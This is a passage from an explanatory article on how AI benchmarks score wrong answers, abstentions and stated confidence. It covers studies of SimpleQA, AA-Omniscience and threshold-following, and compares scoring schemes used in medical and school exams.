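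The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common the incentive is. The ten included MMLU-Pro, GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines. Only WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6. These ten prominent benchmarks aren't a random sample, though developers do compete on them. The researchers also mention a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer.

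Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce false answers. Language models first learn by predicting text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. For a simplified setting, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it describes models before the later stages of training, which can teach them to abstain.

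### Two models on SimpleQA

Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Ideally, a model gets as many questions right as it can and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. According to Kalai and colleagues, people still often use accuracy as the headline result.

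OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA. The last column recalculates their scores from the published percentages, subtracting one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. It answered 51 more questions in every 100 and got only two more right. A penalty of just 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

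### Telling the model the rules

Evaluators have traditionally applied penalties after the test, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions with the scoring rules for errors and abstentions included in the prompt. For a penalty of 1, evaluators could tell the model that a wrong answer loses a point, so it should abstain if its chance of being right is below 50%. For plain accuracy, they could tell it that only right answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess.

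A prompt can reward abstaining instead. A right answer then earns 1 point, an abstention $t$ and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ turns these into 1, 0 and $-L$, so the incentives are the same as with a penalty of $L$. Lindquist's bonus for skipped questions is the special case in which $t$ is the chance level. Kalai and colleagues mostly used rewards in their experiments because the incentive is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

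They ran the two small models on SimpleQA again, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to guess when unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

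With the instruction, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini, so o4-mini originally led because it guessed more often. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got about 6 more right. If its other answers were as accurate as before, about 9% of the extra guesses were correct. That is too many for blind guesses at names and dates, so the model had partial knowledge of the questions it had skipped, but very little.

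### A filter for unreliable answers

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, and the same model judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The code's README, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

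When the prompt contained only the question, the models answered once, and the same answers were scored at each penalty. When the prompt also stated the scoring rule, the models answered again for each penalty. The table gives points per 100 questions, first without the filter and then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
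|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first two columns score the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. The filter cut this share from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, removing between a third and two-thirds of the errors. It also removed some right answers, so accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The remaining errors were mostly ones the model had made twice, which consistency checks usually miss.

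When wrong answers lose a point, the filter helps all four models, whether or not the prompt states the rule. The penalty alone is therefore enough to reverse the incentive. Stating the rule also raises models' scores without the filter. Grok 4's score, for example, rises from 2 to 22.

The third column is weaker evidence for the filter because its gains of 1 to 2 points come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers.

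Stating the rule also changes the comparison between models. On plain accuracy with the question alone, GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points. With an instruction to guess if unsure, Claude rises from 37 to 46 and GPT-5 from 49 to 50, which cuts the lead to 4. About two-thirds of the apparent gap in knowledge was therefore a difference in willingness to guess. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

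At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the filter, even though the prompt stated the rule. This means that less than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and less than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a larger test of the same kind. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and tests on models from several developers helped to keep them difficult. The models can't use search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance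 is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty.

A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per ton. The reply "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $i$ the share of incorrect ones, the benchmark reports three measures:

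$$\text{accuracy} = c \qquad \text{net score} = 100(c - i) \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{1-c}$$

The net score subtracts 1 for each wrong answer and counts partially correct replies as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully correct.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

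In October 2026, the firm released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67).

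### Why the measures disagree

Each of the three measures can be calculated from the other two. In the table, "≈" marks a value calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 4.8 | ≈31% | ≈49% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | ≈−10 | ≈49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | ≈−6 | ≈22% | 26% |
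| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 20 | ≈37% | ≈86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 43 | ≈24% | ≈73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026, v1.1 | 79% | 67 | ≈12% | ≈57% |

In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but its net score was 13 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because it gave so many wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a better net score than GPT-5, although it was less than half as accurate.

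Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. That is a low share, but it is over half of the 21% that the model didn't answer correctly. So the model knows a great deal, and when it doesn't know something, it still guesses more often than not. (The published figures are rounded, so the true hallucination rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

Other leading models guess far less. Artificial Analysis reports hallucination rates of 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 (Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort). Neither is in the top three on net score, and third place is 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 gives at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than they do, but also roughly 8 to 11 more wrong ones. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

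A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. By the same definition, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA was 25% when the prompt contained only the question and 98% when it included an instruction to guess.

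The hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously skipped. Its wrong answers would stay at 12% of the total, but the share of questions it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%.

This affects Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. In the example, their combined contribution would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00, even though the model had only gained right answers. The net score doesn't have this problem, since an extra right answer always raises it.

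### Which penalty is right?

Any single penalty is arbitrary, and the choice can decide which model scores higher. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. That change would give GPT-5 about 14 points and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5 on their existing results, reversing the two models' order. This recalculation is only a rough guide, because the models might have abstained more or less often if told the penalty.

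Kalai and colleagues agree that a 50% threshold doesn't suit every use, because a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers and testing each model at several penalty levels. Users could then look at the results for the stakes that matter to them, and a model that did well across the range would show that it can adjust how readily it abstains.

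They acknowledge that this proposal is weakened by the fact that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model may abstain sensibly when the prompt names a penalty and still guess freely in an ordinary conversation. Tests without a stated rule are closer to normal use, but the evaluator then has to decide how bad each error is. A good result on either kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

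Large penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. If the key marked a perfect model wrong on 3% of questions, the model's accuracy would be 97%, but with a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer its score would be $97 - 27 = 70$. Reliable knowledge should stand out most clearly from informed guessing at high thresholds, so tests at those thresholds need unusually few faulty questions.

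Penalties also work poorly with hedged answers. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a question about who first proposed a well-known thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply combines an admission of not knowing with two suggested names, one of which is right. The grader must mark this as not attempted, so it neither gains nor loses points, though a user might find it helpful. Kalai and colleagues would like evaluations to account for phrases such as "I would guess", which are ignored when answers are graded only as right, wrong or abstained.

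## Does a model that abstains know what it does not know?

A model that replies "I don't know" may lack the answer, or it may withhold a good one. GPT-5-mini, for example, almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when the prompt told it to guess, although its knowledge was the same. An abstention rate therefore depends on how readily the model answers as well as on what it knows. Researchers have been trying to separate these two factors in students since at least the 1950s.

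### Cautious students

Some medical schools give progress tests to students in every year, with questions that a graduate should be able to answer. Beginners can't answer most of them, so the tests often include a "don't know" option that scores zero, while wrong answers lose points.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, gave 337 Dutch radiology trainees 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for wrong answers, then another 100 with neither. They used the score on the second set as the measure of knowledge. That score explained 27% of the variation in penalised scores, beyond what length of training, gender and test version explained, and use of "don't know" explained another 8%. Among trainees with equal measured knowledge, choosing "don't know" on ten more questions in every hundred was associated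 with a penalised score about 4 points lower for men and about 2.5 points lower for women.

Some of that 8% may still be knowledge. A 100-question test measures knowledge imprecisely, and trainees who know less also choose "don't know" more often.

Dutch medical schools later replaced their progress test with one that has no such option. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students through the change. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had skipped more questions tended to do better on the new one. Each additional standard deviation of skipping went with a gain of 0.47 standard deviations in first-year students and 0.22 in fifth-years. If students had skipped only questions on which they had no idea, they should have gained nothing, because the old test's penalty made a blind guess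 worth zero on average. Those who skipped more had probably left out questions they partly knew. However, the pattern varied between groups of students and was reversed in some fifth-years.

It is less clear why some people skip more. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, everyone answered every history question when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, women answered fewer questions than men, although they knew as much and were as confident. Risk attitudes explained less than half of the gap. *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020) reports that when Chile removed the penalty from its university entrance exam, the gender gap in skipped questions shrank, and so did gaps in scores, mainly among high performers. But *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (Perrone and Funk, 2016) found no harm to women from penalties in an economics exam with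 more than 500 students. Risk aversion affected how students answered but not their overall scores.

General questionnaires about risk may also miss the relevant kind of caution. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) found that medical students' attitude to risk in daily life did not predict how many questions they left blank or answered correctly. Their attitude to ambiguous medical information did, but only in one of two exams.

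The "don't know" option can also reduce the noise that guessing adds. Ravesloot and colleagues found that the average reliability of scores was 0.74 with the option and 0.62 without it, where 1 would mean no random error. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite with 298 students, with reliabilities of 0.73 and 0.77 with the option and 0.80 and 0.82 without it. An examiner may also want to reward people who recognise the limits of their knowledge, as a doctor should, but the score then measures that ability as well as knowledge.

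### One added line

Evaluators can tell a language model to abstain when its confidence falls below a stated threshold. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that a model can obey this rule only if it is able to abstain, applies the threshold to its chance of being right, and has a usable estimate of that chance. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model is able to abstain.

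Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from successive training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. The prompts stated the rule as an open rubric, using the version from Kalai and colleagues that rewards abstaining. In half of the comparison, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates on the same 500 questions.

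| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more questions.

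Four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. The result therefore can't be explained by abstention having little room to rise from 93%.

Other changes in wording also affected the abstention rate. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed "I don't know" without any threshold produced 55%, while the rule with a request for a short reply produced 9%. The effect of the added line probably came from naming abstention as a possible reply, not from restricting the format.

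### Impossible decisions

Suppose a model abstains on a question when the threshold is 50% but answers it when the threshold is 90%. If it followed the rule both times, its confidence in its answer was both below 50% and above 90%, which is impossible if that confidence is fixed. An evaluator can therefore detect that the model broke the rule without knowing its confidence level.

Moon looked for contradictions of this kind across five thresholds, without the added line. They occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions, ranging from 1% to 40% across checkpoints. But stating the threshold might have changed a model's estimate, in which case its decisions would be consistent. The count also depends on what qualifies as an abstention. When only replies that declared an abstention in their first sentence qualified, the three models other than OLMo 3 had contradictions on at most 2.3% of questions.

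With the added line, contradictions fell to between 0.2% and 7.6%. This is weak evidence that a model follows the rule, because a model that abstains on every question never contradicts itself. The released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. When told to answer, it was right on 32% of those 483. It may have followed the rule but underestimated its chance of being right on many questions, or it may have ignored the threshold and responded to the words "I abstain".

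Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate it. Moon showed the model its earlier answer, gave the chance that it was correct, such as 70%, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstains when it is 90%. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means that the threshold made no difference and 1 means a perfect switch between answering and abstaining. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and answer and presented only the abstract decision.

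Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the supplied probability, at 0.46 and 0.31. But with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt may not make the same comparison when deciding whether to answer.

### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

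GPT-4o abstained on 57% of questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or the other factors tested did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

However, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it could abstain, scoring 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it skipped. The prompt also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model a reason to abstain even when it favoured an answer.

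To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They first measured how this activity differed between questions where the model strongly favored an answer over abstaining and questions where it did so only weakly. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme, 28.2% without intervention, and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

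This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention. It is weaker evidence that confidence alone controls it, because the researchers chose the questions partly by how much probability the model gave to the abstention option. The difference they added may therefore have included a tendency to abstain regardless of confidence.

The signal that controlled abstention also contained little information about correctness. As the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The extra answers were still right about 51% of the time. A model can thus use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still be poor at recognising what it doesn't know.

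Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%. The model abstained more as the threshold rose, and the threshold influenced its decisions about as much as its confidence did. But it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

### Size, wording or training?

The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Moon used the same form of rule on a related set of questions, but none of the four released small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%. The wording of the rule therefore can't be the main reason the two groups of models behaved differently.

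Model size may be part of the explanation. In three model families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. But two 32-billion-parameter models hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers, while the slightly smaller Gemma did respond to thresholds in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

Gemma responded to the threshold only after the researchers changed the prompt. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. Their results therefore come from models and prompts that already produced many abstentions.

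Their prompts also required the model to choose an answer, silently estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. Dividing the decision into steps may help. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues that Moon describes, models made better decisions when the prompt separated answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected reward.

Training affects how often models abstain. At a threshold of 75% without the added line, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of 1,000 questions, while Tulu 3, a model of similar size, abstained on 5%. OLMo 3's rate had risen from 48% to 70% during one stage of its training. These differences are in how readily the models abstain, and they don't show whether training can teach a model to follow a threshold.

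### Teaching models when to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve abstention by changing only the prompt. Their prompt requests a confidence estimate, states the points for each outcome and lists principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If the model abstains, a second prompt makes it guess, which shows the answer it withheld.

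They then subtract the share of right answers the model withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld. Suppose model A abstains on the 40 questions it would have to guess. It withholds all 30 of its wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones, so its score is 100% − 14% = 86%. Model B has the same 70% chance of being right on each question, so its score averages zero however often it abstains.

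On PopQA, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones, a difference of 44 points after rounding. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number gave a difference of 48 points, so the full prompt was slightly worse than a simple cutoff. The full prompt was better than the cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (38 points to 33) and Llama-3-8B (49 to 28). When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, Llama abstained on 99.8% of questions.

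Zong and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini about extreme payoffs, without giving it the list of principles. The table gives the confidence threshold that each set of payoffs implies.

| Right, wrong, abstain | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

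Raising the penalty for a wrong answer a hundredfold had almost no effect. When the reward for abstaining was 40 times the reward for a right answer, the model still gave 68% of its right answers, although it would have scored highest by abstaining every time. It responded to the reward for abstaining, but it didn't calculate which action would score highest.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the easier threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. Training a version on four thresholds fixed most of this. That version answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%, and made contradictory decisions on only 0.1% of questions. But its abstention still depended on the form of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question,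 it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

Reinforcement learning has had a similar problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-14B, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. Before training, the model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those wrong. The best of four training methods reduced these figures to 28% and 22%. Yet when the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions answered fell by only 2.0 points. It fell by 2.2 points under a method whose rewards ignored the stated threshold, so the model became more cautious but did not learn to follow the threshold closely.

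The training method may limit how much the model learns about the threshold $t$. A right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, and the method compared each reply's reward with the average for other replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, changing $t$ shifts every reward by the same amount and the comparisons stay the same. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from questions where some of its replies are abstentions.

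### A threshold outside the model

Developers can instead leave the decision to a separate program. The model always answers, a second step estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the program shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the answers and estimates stay fixed, the program's decisions can't contradict each other, because it never shows an answer at one threshold that it would withhold at a lower one.

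Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, took the probability of "True" and adjusted it using questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, this filter released answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those were right. With a penalty of 1, the filter scored about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with about 5 for the prompt with the added line. At 75%, the filter scored about 5 points and the prompt about 3, too close to say which was better.

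These results favour the filter because Moon adjusted its estimates on questions from the same test. A filter adjusted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at a threshold of 75% did worse than abstaining on every question. Its estimates were too high for the new questions, and the program had no way to detect that. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for one penalty beat an outside threshold when penalties were high.

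A better estimate of whether an answer is correct helps on familiar questions. Terven and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. Using this copy instead of the untrained model's adjusted judgement raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and lowered the error rate from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 43% of the answers the copy accepted were marked wrong, and the score was slightly below zero, which is what a model that always abstains would get. The marking was too strict, since a reviewer judged 40 of 62 checked "errors" to be right, but correcting those marks still didn't lift the score above zero.

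### What to report with an abstention rate

An abstention rate is hard to interpret without the exact prompt, since one added line can change it by 70 points. Testing several thresholds, with and without a line that mentions abstention, would show how much the rate depends on the wording. Evaluators should also report how often a model declines a question at a low threshold and answers it at a higher one.

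To find out whether a model abstains on the right questions, evaluators need to know what it would have answered. They can ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, and report how many right and wrong answers the model withheld. Similarly, according to *The progress test of medicine*, Dutch students who chose "don't know" also marked the option they thought most likely, and the results suggested that they had been withholding partial knowledge. Evaluators can then compare the model's choices of which questions to answer with those made by a simple confidence cutoff that gives the same number of answers. The number must match because a model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions.

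They also need to say what counts as an abstention. In Moon's tests without the added line, about 13% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence. The grading model counted another 8% as abstentions because they never committed to an answer. One reasoning model's abstention rate was 20% by the grading model's count, but 1% when only first-sentence declarations were counted.

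## What do stated confidence and second choices add to a score?

When a model chooses between answering and abstaining, evaluators learn at most whether its confidence was above or below a threshold. They can learn more by asking for the confidence itself, or for the other options the model considers possible. In 1965 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that tests could measure partial knowledge if examinees gave a probability for every option. This requires a scoring rule that gives them no incentive to exaggerate their confidence.

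### Rules that reward honest probabilities

Suppose examinees earned the probability they assigned to the right option. Model B, which assigns 70% to its choice and 10% to each other option, would earn 0.52 points on average if it reported those probabilities, but 0.70 if it reported 100% for its choice.

Under a proper scoring rule, examinees get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really hold. Shuford, Albert and Massengill described how to construct an almost unlimited number of such rules. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. If an examinee gives option $i$ the probability $q_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, the score is

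$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect answer scores 0, and certainty about a wrong option scores 2. If the true probabilities are $p_i$, the expected score is

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)^2 + 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The examinee's report affects only the first sum, which is zero when every $q_i$ equals $p_i$ and positive otherwise. The examinee therefore does best by reporting its probabilities honestly.

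If model B reports honest probabilities, it scores 0.12 when it is right and 1.32 when it is wrong, or 0.48 on average. Claiming certainty would worsen its average to 0.60. Model A scores 0 on the 60 questions it knows and 0.75 on each of the 40 where it gives every option 25%, so it averages 0.30. The Brier score separates the two models even though both have 70% accuracy.

This score doesn't measure how many answers a model knows, though. A model that knew 36 answers and guessed blindly on the other 64 would also average 0.48, with an accuracy of only 52%. A model that knew 70 answers and was certain of a wrong option on the other 30 would average 0.60, the worst score of the four models, although it knows the most answers. As with penalties, A loses its lead if it can't distinguish the answers it knows from those it doesn't. If it reported B's probabilities on every question, it would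 also score 0.48.

### Three levels of certainty

In certainty-based marking, examinees choose an answer and then state how sure they are of it using one of three levels instead of an exact probability. The levels work as follows, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right.

| Level | Right | Wrong | Expected marks | Best choice when $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | +1 | 0 | $p$ | below 2/3 |
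| 2 (middle) | +2 | −2 | $4p - 2$ | between 2/3 and 0.8 |
| 3 (high) | +3 | −6 | $9p - 6$ | above 0.8 |

The switching points are where neighbouring levels have equal expected marks. Setting $p = 4p - 2$ gives 2/3, and setting $4p - 2 = 9p - 6$ gives 0.8. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, calls the scheme proper because students can't expect to gain by overstating or understating their confidence. By the time of Gardner-Medwin's *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (2006), University College London had used it in 17 medical exams, each with 250–300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for teachers who use that online course software, recommends numbered levels because people disagree about what "sure" and "very sure" mean.

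A's expected score is 190 out of 300, with 180 marks for the answers it knows and 10 for lucky guesses at level 1. B's expected score is 80 if it always chooses level 2. The model that knows 70 answers and is misinformed about the rest gets 30, because it loses 180 marks for confident errors.

Lucky guesses still count under this scheme, since a wrong answer at level 1 loses nothing. The levels are also coarse. Answers with an 85% chance and a 99% chance of being right both belong at level 3, so a high level doesn't necessarily indicate reliable knowledge.

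### Crossing out options and trying again

Examinees can also show partial knowledge without giving probabilities. In elimination scoring, they cross out the options they believe are wrong. In the traditional version, each wrong option they cross out earns $1/(C-1)$ points, where $C$ is the number of options, and crossing out the right answer loses a point, so crossing out options at random earns nothing on average.

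Two models can each get half of their four-option questions right in different ways. One always rules out two distractors and guesses between the remaining options. The other knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest. Elimination scoring gives the first model 67 points per 100 questions and the second 33.

Whether partial knowledge deserves so much credit is a matter of judgement. An alternative rule by Arnold and Arnold gives less. An examinee who crosses out $x$ distractors and keeps the right answer earns

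$$\frac{x}{(C-x)(C-1)}$$

and one who crosses out the right answer loses $1/(C-1)$, however many other options they crossed out. Ruling out two of four options now earns 1/3 of a point, so both models in the example get 33. That is also what a guess between the last two options would earn on average under Holzinger's correction, but the examinee gets it without any luck.

*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) tested this rule in real exams with 683 medical students. Students left more than one option open on about 15–19% of questions, most often two. They left fewer questions blank than under ordinary penalties, and their scores didn't differ significantly after adjustment for ability and gender. Ordinary penalties had evidently forced students to either guess or abstain on many questions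 where they had partial knowledge.

In answer-until-correct scoring, the examinee is told when an answer is wrong and tries again. With four options, a correct answer on the first, second, third or fourth attempt earns 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 points. Blind guessing earns an average of half a point per question, which inflates the total. The success rate on second attempts is more informative. After one wrong answer, a blind guesser picks correctly from the remaining three options a third of the time, while a model that had correctly narrowed the options to two would always succeed.

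The schemes give A and B the following expected scores on 100 questions.

| Scoring | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Certainty-based marks, out of 300 | 190 | 80 |
| Traditional elimination, out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer until correct, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

The last two schemes don't separate the models, because neither model has any information about which option is second best. These schemes can only detect partial knowledge that distinguishes among the remaining options.

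### Thirty-one models under different rules

*Check The Scoreboard* tested all of these schemes on 31 models, using 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The table shows how closely the models' ARC ranking after each change matched their ranking by plain accuracy.

| Change | Correlation with the ranking by accuracy |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
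| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Certainty-based marking | 0.95 |
| Prompt reworded | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

Certainty-based marking barely changed the models' ranking, probably because most models reported high confidence on nearly every ARC question. They did the same on MMLU, but many reported lower confidence on the harder SuperGPQA, so their stated confidence partly reflected difficulty.

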